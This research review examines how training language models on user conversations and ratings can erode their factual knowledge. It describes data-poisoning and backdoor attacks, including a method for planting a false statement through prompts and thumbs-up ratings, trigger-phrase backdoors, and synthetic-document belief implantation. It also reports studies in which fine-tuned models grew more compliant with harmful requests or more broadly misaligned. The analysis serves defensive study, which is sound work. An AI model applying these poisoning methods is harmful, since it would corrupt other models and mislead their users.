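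Firmly held answers have some protection in self-distillation, but a belief can become easier to erode as it weakens. When the method trains on a sampled token, the push on that token's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) is the signal times one minus the token's current probability. With a signal of −0.49, the push on "Canberra" is about −0.01 when its probability is 0.98 and −0.15 when it is 0.70. The optimiser rescales updates, so these numbers are useful for comparing the two cases, not for predicting how far the model will move.

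The training signal also depends on how the answer and the reply are worded. Once an answer has named Canberra, a second mention is likely even when the model can see the user's objection, so the signal there should be weaker. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the signal was strongest early in an answer and then faded. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a step-by-step critique of the model's solution with a separate reference solution. The critique produced negative signals mainly at errors, while the reference solution produced them almost everywhere, even when the model's answer was fully correct. A user who pastes in a long, differently worded account of Sydney's history might likewise produce negative signals across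 much of the answer, not only at the name of the capital.

### Which replies carry weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method learns only when the user writes again. A user who reads "Canberra", accepts it and leaves contributes no triple. The researchers discarded about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback, one of their sources, because these contained only one prompt and one answer. For a well-known fact, many people who could confirm the answer may contribute nothing, so most of the signal may come from people who object.

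The method's prompt could also make the model easier to persuade than in an ordinary chat. The user's reply appears before the answer, so "No, it's Sydney" serves as advance guidance instead of an objection to something the model has already said, and the prompt includes an instruction to use that guidance. Tests in which users dispute a completed answer may therefore poorly predict the size of the signal.

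Re-scoring an old answer also gives the model no chance to work out whether the user is right. Lee found that when models lack room to reason, giving in to false objections and accepting valid ones behave like one general tendency to change the answer. When models have room to reason, these behave as separate tendencies. Lee did not test self-distillation, but its training signals may come from the condition in which models are worse at telling false objections from valid ones. Some models do this very poorly. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model told that it was wrong abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones.

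Removing a model's tendency to give in to users may also remove some of its ability to respond to corrections, which self-distillation needs. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights supporting sycophancy made open models less sycophantic but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Before the removal, the models sided more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user when the two disagreed, so they distinguished between sources to some extent.

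Kleine Buening and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect their method to serve users. Under idealised assumptions, they show that the signal for a whole answer, averaged over the user's possible replies, equals the user's reward for that answer minus a normalising term. But a user who firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may reward "Sydney", so under these assumptions the method favours answers the user agrees with, whether or not they are accurate.

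One assumption, that the model uses Bayes' rule to infer the earlier answer from the user's reply, also fits objections badly. A user is much more likely to write "No, it's Sydney" after "Canberra" than after "Sydney", so strictly applying the rule would make "Canberra" more probable. In practice, the method can learn from objections because models treat them as guidance about what to say.

### Results on real conversations

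Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations, or around 50,000 triples. The curated set came from WildFeedback, which keeps roughly 3% of WildChat's conversations by looking for signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. This selects for objections, whether or not they are true. The uncurated set was a random sample of similar size from WildChat. During training, the models re-scored logged answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

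| Test | Before training | After curated conversations | After uncurated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

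Training on curated conversations improved every score, while training on uncurated ones produced smaller gains on three tests and slight losses on the other two. The MMLU-Pro scores of the three other models trained on curated conversations changed by no more than 0.3 points. This is good evidence that two passes through ordinary chat data need not cause a general collapse in knowledge.

A smaller experiment shows how quickly self-distillation can change a model's behavior. A simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, or about three weight updates at 16 interactions per batch, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. The researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, and the model's style quickly reversed too.

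This reversal is partly reassuring, since it suggests that later feedback can undo earlier lessons. If a model started answering "Sydney", users who know better could correct it, and it might accept those corrections readily. That safeguard would be weaker for an obscure fact that few users could check. But the experiment tested only style, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also examined replies that were unrelated to the answer. In one example, the user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers, and the signals on the email were close to zero. A few unrelated replies produced weak positive signals. These were illustrative examples, not a measurement across all 50,000 triples, but they suggest that an ordinary change of topic teaches the model little.

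A false correction is different because it is relevant to the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals", so deliberate poisoning can affect the model in the same way as an honest mistake. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt that contains the reply. They did not test whether this would keep the model answering "Canberra" while still letting it learn from true corrections.

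### What average scores can miss

A model can lose facts without its average score falling if it gains correct answers elsewhere. Suppose retraining causes a model to lose 50 correct answers on a 10,000-question test but gain 130 others, perhaps because it follows the required format more reliably. Its score rises by 0.8 points, the same gain Qwen3-8B made on MMLU-Pro after training on curated conversations.

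The test may also ask about very few of the affected facts. If false corrections eroded 500 facts out of a million, a test of 10,000 chosen at random would include about five of them. If the model got all five wrong, its score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points. If the test scores only the model's most probable answer, a fall in the probability of "Canberra" from 0.98 to 0.60 would not change the score.

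TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, is closer to the Canberra case. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the model's score fell from 36.6% to 36.5% after training on user conversations, a net loss of about one question in 800. The standard error was 1.7 points. The researchers do not report how many answers changed in each direction, or whether any of the questions concerned facts that users had disputed.

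Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that average accuracy can change little when the context contains false information. They trained models on mathematics problems using self-distillation. The version of the model that supplied the targets also saw a final answer, which was correct in some training runs and wrong in others. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

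| Answer shown during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No self-distillation | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct answer | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, from a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong answer, from a random rule | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Qwen3-1.7B improved whether the answers in its training data were right or wrong, and OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse either way. A developer could not have discovered from the average scores that the training data was full of wrong answers. But competition problems test reasoning, and a wrong final answer to one problem does not necessarily harm the method a model uses for the next. The experiment did not test whether the models remembered any of the wrong answers.

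### Experiments with misleading and irrelevant feedback

No one appears to have published a test that trains a model by self-distillation on users' false factual corrections and then checks its answers to neutral questions about the same facts. A similar experiment in *UniSD* (2026) replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 5–20% of 2,000 science examples, but only in the text shown to the version of the model that supplied the training targets. With the two most robust variants of self-distillation, accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of its level with clean data. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 5.2 points when the errors were in the training targets.

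This result favours self-distillation over copying false answers. In self-distillation, the wrong answer influences how the model scores its own attempt, but the model isn't trained to imitate it. One of the robust variants gave more weight to signals that agreed across different contexts, a protection that Kleine Buening and colleagues' basic method lacks. The reported result is average accuracy on clean questions, so it doesn't show whether the model adopted particular false answers. Many users repeating the same error, such as "Sydney", would also differ from scattered wrong answers to unrelated questions.

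A safety experiment with a set-up similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues' gives more cause for concern. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. Simulated users accepted the refusals and often praised them. During training, the share of harmful requests the model complied with on a separate test rose from 31% to as much as 64% when it generated its training answers with the feedback in view, and 55% when it generated them without it.

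Even an unrelated phrase could have this effect. When the researchers replaced a user's feedback with the fixed phrase "I like Owls", compliance reached 73% with answers generated without the phrase in view. Li and colleagues found that an unrelated worked solution shifted the model's predictions more than three times as much as the correct final answer alone. These results qualify the finding that unrelated chat messages produce almost no signal, because small shifts can build up when training repeats them on the same prompts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment, with changes concentrated in the first few tokens of each answer.

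The results may not carry over to factual beliefs. A refusal can depend heavily on how an answer begins, whereas knowledge of Australia's capital might be more stable. The researchers also selected the training stage that showed the most harmful behaviour on a validation set, and training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce the effect. Still, the model became less safe without any user asking it to, and its performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the change.

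## Can a few users change what a model tells everyone?

A few users can deliberately change what a model tells everyone, at least with a small model on a multiple-choice test. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that someone who can only type prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make a model favour a false statement when other people ask about the subject. The attacker never sees the training data and can't edit the model's answers. Sincere users can also write prompts and rate answers, so the attack gives a rough idea of how much ratings could damage a model's factual accuracy.

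### How a rating can plant a false statement

Users can only reward what the model has said, and a model that firmly believes the answer is "Venus" will almost never say "Mercury". Hilel and colleagues solved this by writing prompts that led the model to produce the false statement some of the time and a harmless one the rest. They upvoted the false outputs, then trained the model on the ratings with KTO. The false statement became more likely even without those prompts.

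A simplified calculation shows why the attacker wants the false statement only some of the time. Treat each answer as one option that the model gives with probability $p$. As in self-distillation, the push from a thumbs-up on the option's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, since an answer the model always gives can't become more likely. But the model has to produce the answer before anyone can rate it, so the average push per conversation is proportional to

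$$p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, so the attacker's ratings are about 250 times as effective as those of someone who asks the plain question and hopes for "Mercury". Thumbs-down ratings on "Venus" wouldn't help that person much, because their effect on an answer with a probability of 0.999 is also only about 0.001.

Stronger models also comply with such prompts. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report in a workshop poster that Zephyr-7B has a 68% chance of producing the attacker's statement, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5 and 43% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure covers only this first step, not what would happen if OpenAI trained on the ratings.

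OpenAI has seen a similar spread from an artificial context to ordinary questions in its own products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, and training then spread the habit to other modes. The reward didn't come from users, and mentioning goblins is a matter of style. The case shows that what a model learns in one context can spread to others, but not that false facts spread as easily.

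### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

For their main test, Hilel and colleagues invented an animal called a wag and tried to teach Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, that wags live in the African jungle. They trained it on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from a public preference dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, so they should have changed the model little. The researchers then showed the model pairs of statements, one false and one harmless, and counted how often it gave the false one a higher probability.

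| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option preferred before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wags, using the special prompt alone | 5% | 51% |
| Wags, with the plain question added to the prompt | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% |
| Computer code with a security check turned off | 0–3% | 53% |

The code experiment used 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a separate test where the attacker could write the training answers directly, the model chose the false claim about wags 97% of the time. In the tests on facts, scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%.

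The attack looks much weaker when the model has to answer in its own words. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Hilel and colleagues asked open-ended questions such as "What is a wag?" and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The false facts mostly did not appear, reaching 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The poster reports 11% for the fictional animal and 8% for the financial news, both at large data volumes.

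Part of the gap may come from how the multiple-choice test works. A retrained model asked about the Federal Reserve might give 10% of its probability to a false headline about interest rates and divide the other 90% equally among 50 true descriptions of what the Fed does, or 1.8% each. The headline would then beat every true description in a two-way comparison, even though nine in ten users would read something true.

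Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured the same kind of distortion in the opposite direction. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. In two-way comparisons, a model with 86 million weights preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. When Krestnikov counted every wrong solution the error generator could produce, the correct one held only 59.0% of the probability. Two-way comparisons favour whichever side has fewer versions, which was the truth in this experiment but may be the falsehood in an attack that repeats one headline.

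Choosing the headline also doesn't require the model to give up a true belief. In one of Hilel and colleagues' training examples, the harmless alternative to a false report of an emergency rate rise is a sentence about the tools the Fed uses to manage the economy, and the two don't contradict each other. The two kinds of test also used different training settings. For the open-ended questions, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a fifth and trained on the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing.

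The result also depends on the training method. When Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, the success rates were much lower, at 11% and 5%. They call the results comparable, and in the abstract of the version presented in 2026, *LLM Hypnosis*, they conclude that the vulnerability is "not loss-specific". The numbers support only the weaker claim that DPO does not rule the attack out.

Companies may also use ratings less directly than either method does. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a team that trains chatbots for public release found that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and goodbyes are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. The team used the predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. In such a pipeline, an attacker's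 ratings would first have to change the predictions, and the false answer would still have to compete on other scores. OpenAI used ratings more directly in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but still as one of several reward signals.

Hilel and colleagues conclude that overriding a model's existing knowledge is harder than adding a behaviour, such as a bad coding habit. Even their tests on facts involved little overriding. Zephyr had no earlier belief about wags, and before any poisoning it already preferred the false financial news in about a third of the comparisons. A fact that appears in thousands of a model's training documents, such as Venus being the hottest planet, should be harder to dislodge, but the experiments didn't test one.

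### The number of bad ratings or their share?

An attacker would struggle to supply 10% of a large company's feedback, which would be 100,000 ratings if the company trained on a million. But if a few hundred poisoned ratings were enough regardless of the total, one determined person could supply them, unless the company limited how much each account could contribute.

Hilel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback separately in the financial news experiment to find out which matters more. They did 60 training runs for each of four false headlines at every setting. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the model preferred the false headline in 75–87% of comparisons. Adding ordinary feedback had a smaller effect.

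| Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share | False headline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 73% |

Five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the poisoned share from 33% to 9%, but the attack still mostly worked. Its effect, measured against models trained on the same ordinary feedback without poison, fell from 58 percentage points to 41. The experiment used at most 10,000 ordinary examples, so it can't show whether 1,000 poisoned ratings would still matter among millions.

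Earlier studies usually reported only the share of data that was poisoned. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied that share from 0.01% to 5% of a preference dataset and measured how often the model mentioned a name that the attacker wanted to promote. The logarithm of that frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. If the dataset stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the share, so such a test can't separate their effects.

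Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested on a much larger scale whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid documents in the training text that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. This held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

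They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. They did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the rest of a realistic training process.

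Both studies support thinking in counts rather than percentages, but their attacks differ. Souly and colleagues' attacker could write the training text, while Hilel and colleagues' attacker could only rate what the model wrote. Souly and colleagues' models also behaved normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, so a user who asked about Venus would have noticed nothing. The attack through ratings, by contrast, is meant to affect people who ask ordinary questions.

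The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data because the clean data may contain nothing that counters them. None of the clean text in Souly and colleagues' experiment showed the trigger phrase followed by sensible writing, so adding more of it would do little to weaken the association. The ordinary feedback in Hilel and colleagues' experiments was also unrelated to wags or the false headlines, and those subjects worked much like a trigger.

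Clean data can even make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and answered with names that had gone out of use since the 19th century. The model rarely took on a 19th-century persona when Michael asked it general questions. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the persona appeared in 71.9% of answers to Michael. They explain that the clean examples show the model that the task doesn't call for old-fashioned answers, so it associates those answers with the name Michael instead.

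This could help or hurt an attacker who uses ratings. If training ties the false claim to its subject, ordinary feedback about other subjects won't remove it. If training ties the claim to the attacker's special prompt, ordinary feedback could confine it to that prompt, which nobody else uses. Hilel and colleagues did not test which of these happens. Clarke and colleagues also cite a 2023 RLHF study by Rando and Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every harmful request. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is therefore not always constant, and RLHF is closer to training on ratings than pretraining is.

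When errors are scattered across many subjects, their share of the data does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted part of the pretraining data and found that the models became worse at predicting clean text, by an amount that grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. A thousand users who are wrong about a thousand different things resemble this case, but a thousand who are all wrong about the hottest planet are more like attackers.

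### Sincere users who share a misconception

People who share a misconception give consistent feedback without planning to, and models have trouble filtering out consistent errors. When Krestnikov replaced the random mistakes in the mathematics problems with a single false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution held only 43.5–48.8% of the probability, whatever the model's size. Much of the shortfall below 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, so the models had essentially no preference for the truth. (A false rule of a different kind did lose to the correct answer, so consistency doesn't always protect an error.)

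Random errors in ratings do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with a quarter of the labels random were 80.4% accurate on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy was still 75.7% when half the labels were random.

Sincere users who are mistaken differ from attackers mainly in that other users' ratings oppose theirs. An attacker can pick a subject that nobody else rates, but people who think Mercury is the hottest planet rate answers to the same question as people who know it is Venus. If a developer fits a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula, and $m$ ratings favour "Mercury" while $t$ favour "Venus", the best-fitting reward for "Mercury" minus that for "Venus" is $\log(m/t)$.

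| Ratings for "Mercury" | Ratings for "Venus" | Reward gap in favour of "Mercury" |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 250 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 250 | 1,000 | −1.4 |

Adding a million ratings about recipes would not change this table, provided the reward model can tell recipes from planets. By this reasoning, a group of users' influence depends on their share of the ratings on a given question. The ordinary feedback that Hilel and colleagues used contained no ratings opposing the attack, and no one seems to have repeated the attack with truthful users rating the same subject.

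Common misconceptions could easily produce about as many ratings as the attack used. Suppose 100,000 people ask which planet is hottest, 30% of them believe it is Mercury, and each group rates 0.6% of answers, as users of the programming assistant Cider Chat did. Mistaken users would then give 180 ratings, close to the 200 poisoned examples in the experiment on wags, but users who know the answer would give 420. If each group favours the answer it believes, the reward gap is −0.8, which favours "Venus".

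Attackers can also exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that combining many people's preferences gives some of them a reason to misreport their own. A sincere user who is 60% sure of "Mercury" might choose it in six comparisons out of ten, while an attacker would choose it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats RLHF as a kind of vote and finds that this advantage disappears in the limit where everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. Each rating from a sincere user who is certain of a falsehood would therefore influence the model as much as an attacker's.

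If sincere users' questions reveal what they believe, their feedback may change only the answers they get, as happened with the gullible 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Hilel and colleagues' attacker avoids this limit by asking for the false statement without expressing any belief, and by adding the plain question that other people will ask.

Sincere users most resemble the attackers when nearly everyone who asks about a subject shares the same false belief. Suppose a village has a false legend about who built its bridge, and almost everyone who asks a chatbot about the bridge has heard the legend. Their ratings would agree, their questions might not reveal what they believe, and few people who knew better would be there to outvote them. The model would probably also know little about the bridge, so any correct belief it held would be weak.

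## After training on falsehoods, does a model still believe the truth?

A chatbot that has learned to answer that Mercury is the hottest planet may no longer represent Venus as the hottest, or it may still do so and merely say otherwise. Users get the wrong answer either way, but the difference matters to the developer, partly because a 2026 experiment links a surviving belief in the truth to bad behaviour on subjects unrelated to the falsehood.

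### How to measure belief

The most direct test is to ask a neutral question and have a person or another model judge the answer. This measures what users see, but a model can repeat a claim without using it in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore also set tasks that depend on the claim indirectly. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance.

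A model can consistently repeat a falsehood it was trained on but make little use of it when answering other questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, eight models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital to the true one 95.8–100% of the time. The models then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's capital was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals.

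Multiple-choice probabilities can reveal erosion before the answer changes. When one small model still preferred the true capital after the false training, the true capital's lead over the false one had typically shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. But the method covers only the options the tester lists, and its results can differ from what the model writes. Some models in the same study wrote the false capital while giving the true one a higher score. In Hilel and colleagues' attack through ratings, by contrast, the false statement was often preferred in comparisons but rarely appeared in open answers.

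A linear truthfulness probe uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers run many statements known to be true or false through the model, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They then use that sum to score the disputed statement. If "Mercury is the hottest planet" scores like the known truths, then by this measure the model treats it as true.

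It is hard to know what a probe's weighted sum is measuring. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to simple affirmative statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards in some early layers, though not in the middle layers. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the model has lost the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses cases in which a probe fitted in the wrong context fails while the information remains readable.

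Truth probes are particularly weak at detecting sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) collected cases where Llama-3.3-70B had changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods could barely distinguish these from cases where it kept its answer, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe whose training data included sycophantic answers did well, so the activations did contain the information. A developer who checked a retrained chatbot with an ordinary truth probe could easily miss this kind of sycophancy.

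The remaining method is to argue with the model. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had been trained on something false, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had a second model debate them for four turns. A belief that a model abandons when challenged may be shallow, but a sycophantic model also abandons correct answers that it gives when unchallenged. After training on user chats, the test is therefore informative only if the tester also argues against facts the training did not contradict and compares the results.

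### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to Qwen3.6-27B in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had the model write wrong answers to mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and questions about the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels. In an example from a smaller model, the question is where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The mildest wrong answer is Madrid, and the worst says the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

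The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on each level of wrong answers in each domain, and on correct answers as a control. They then asked the copies unrelated questions meant to expose bad values or aims. Earlier work had found that training on harmful data in a narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The wrong answers in this study were harmless, yet in mathematics the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The other domains showed the same pattern. The less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned copy became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU hardly changed.

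The measures of belief disagreed after training. In open answers, the models were about as wrong as their training data, but in multiple choice they still preferred the true answer. The more wrong the training data was, the less well the truthfulness probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

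The truth survived in multiple choice, which is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers tested the model on questions that were not in the training data. Training a model to answer wrongly in general need not erase facts that the training never contradicted. The experiment also can't show whether the multiple-choice result or the probe better reflects what the model believes. The most disbelieved answers were also the most absurd, so some feature of absurd answers other than disbelief could explain part of the misalignment.

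### One false fact at a time

A second experiment more closely resembles a user's false correction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. They produced answers to 120 questions for each fact. The questions didn't assume the fact was true or false, and included requests for pub-quiz questions and advice on phone roaming in Paris.

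They produced the false answers in two ways. In the "instructed" version, a hidden prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always based on the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. In the "immersive" version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, and the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers deleted both prompts before training, so the model learned only from the answers. Both sets asserted the same falsehood, but the immersive answers made it part of a coherent story instead of merely stating it.

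They measured the surviving belief in the truth with a probe:

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores for statements of the true and false versions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. The result is positive if the true version still scores higher on average and negative if the false version now does.

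Every model trained on the instructed answers stated the false fact when asked. The models differed in how much of the old belief remained, and those that kept more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. The 0.96 appears to leave out a fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted. With only 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93, by the usual approximation.

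The story implanted the falsehood more deeply. It pushed most models below zero on the probe measure, and it caused less misalignment than the instructed version did on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on one set of questions. Even at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly with the story, so the probe measure doesn't capture every difference between the two versions.

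All of these models are from the Qwen and Gemma families, and each was trained by supervised fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO, which several methods for learning from users rely on.

### Why screening the data missed the difference

Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact training dataset as harmful, and GPT-4o, prompted to score harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of answers in datasets of bad medical and risky financial advice. Llama Guard also flagged 48.8% of the prudent financial advice, which suggests that its flags depend partly on the subject.

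A simple word-count classifier distinguished the instructed answers from the immersive ones with 89.3% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above guessing, on a fact left out of its training data. It had learned wording tied to particular facts, which doesn't help predict which dataset will do more damage.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as dishonesty. Projecting a dataset onto these directions measures how strongly it expresses each trait. This method did detect falsehood, since both false datasets scored higher than true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two false datasets scored about the same, even though one misaligned the model more. When the researchers compared them on seven individual facts, only sycophancy was clearly higher in the instructed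 answers for every fact. That may reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification more than the misalignment the answers later caused.

A developer who trains on chats would have trouble catching a false correction about a referendum or a planet with a harm filter, because the correction contains nothing the filter looks for. The persona vectors would do better, but they would flag both honest mistakes and deeply implanted errors without distinguishing between them.

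### When the falsehood replaces the truth

Slocum and colleagues tried to make models believe false claims as fully as possible. Their most successful method, synthetic-document fine-tuning, trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat one claim as true. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and they tested 24 false claims.

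The models used most of these false claims in related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade their opponent. Thinking for longer didn't help them find the truth. In one run, a reasoning model recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Telling a model in its prompt that a claim was true also changed its answers, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

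Trained beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim was a strong predictor of how well the training would work.

Ordinary truth probes scored most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that could separate the two groups. They could still pick out most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

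Such a separation doesn't prove disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have relied on those words. Similarly, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that fine-tuning five models on wrong answers made honest and dishonest conditions easier to separate, but the change could reflect traces of the fine-tuning itself.

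Repetition can also overturn a model's belief in well-known facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models on a mix of true and false statements about the same 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how many of the statements were false.

| Share of training statements that were false | Share of answers that were false | Average lead of the correct answer in the last layers |
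|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The last column compares the raw scores of the correct and false answers inside the network, and a negative number means the false answer scored higher. When most of the training statements were false, the model's internal preference changed along with its answers, which is evidence against a general rule that models keep the truth internally. The change often came suddenly after a long stable period, so a test shortly beforehand could have found nothing wrong.

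The table also supports the argument that true statements about a fact protect a model's belief in it. With nine true statements for every false one, the models rarely adopted the falsehood. With equal numbers of each, they adopted it less than a third of the time, but the correct answer no longer led on average.

Churina and colleagues restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from the clean model into the damaged one. The damaged model's later layers could therefore still turn good information into a correct answer, but the model may not have kept that information itself, since the copied activations came from the clean model.

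### False facts in the prompt

A user's correction normally reaches a model through its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document, and then tested the model with claims it had never seen.

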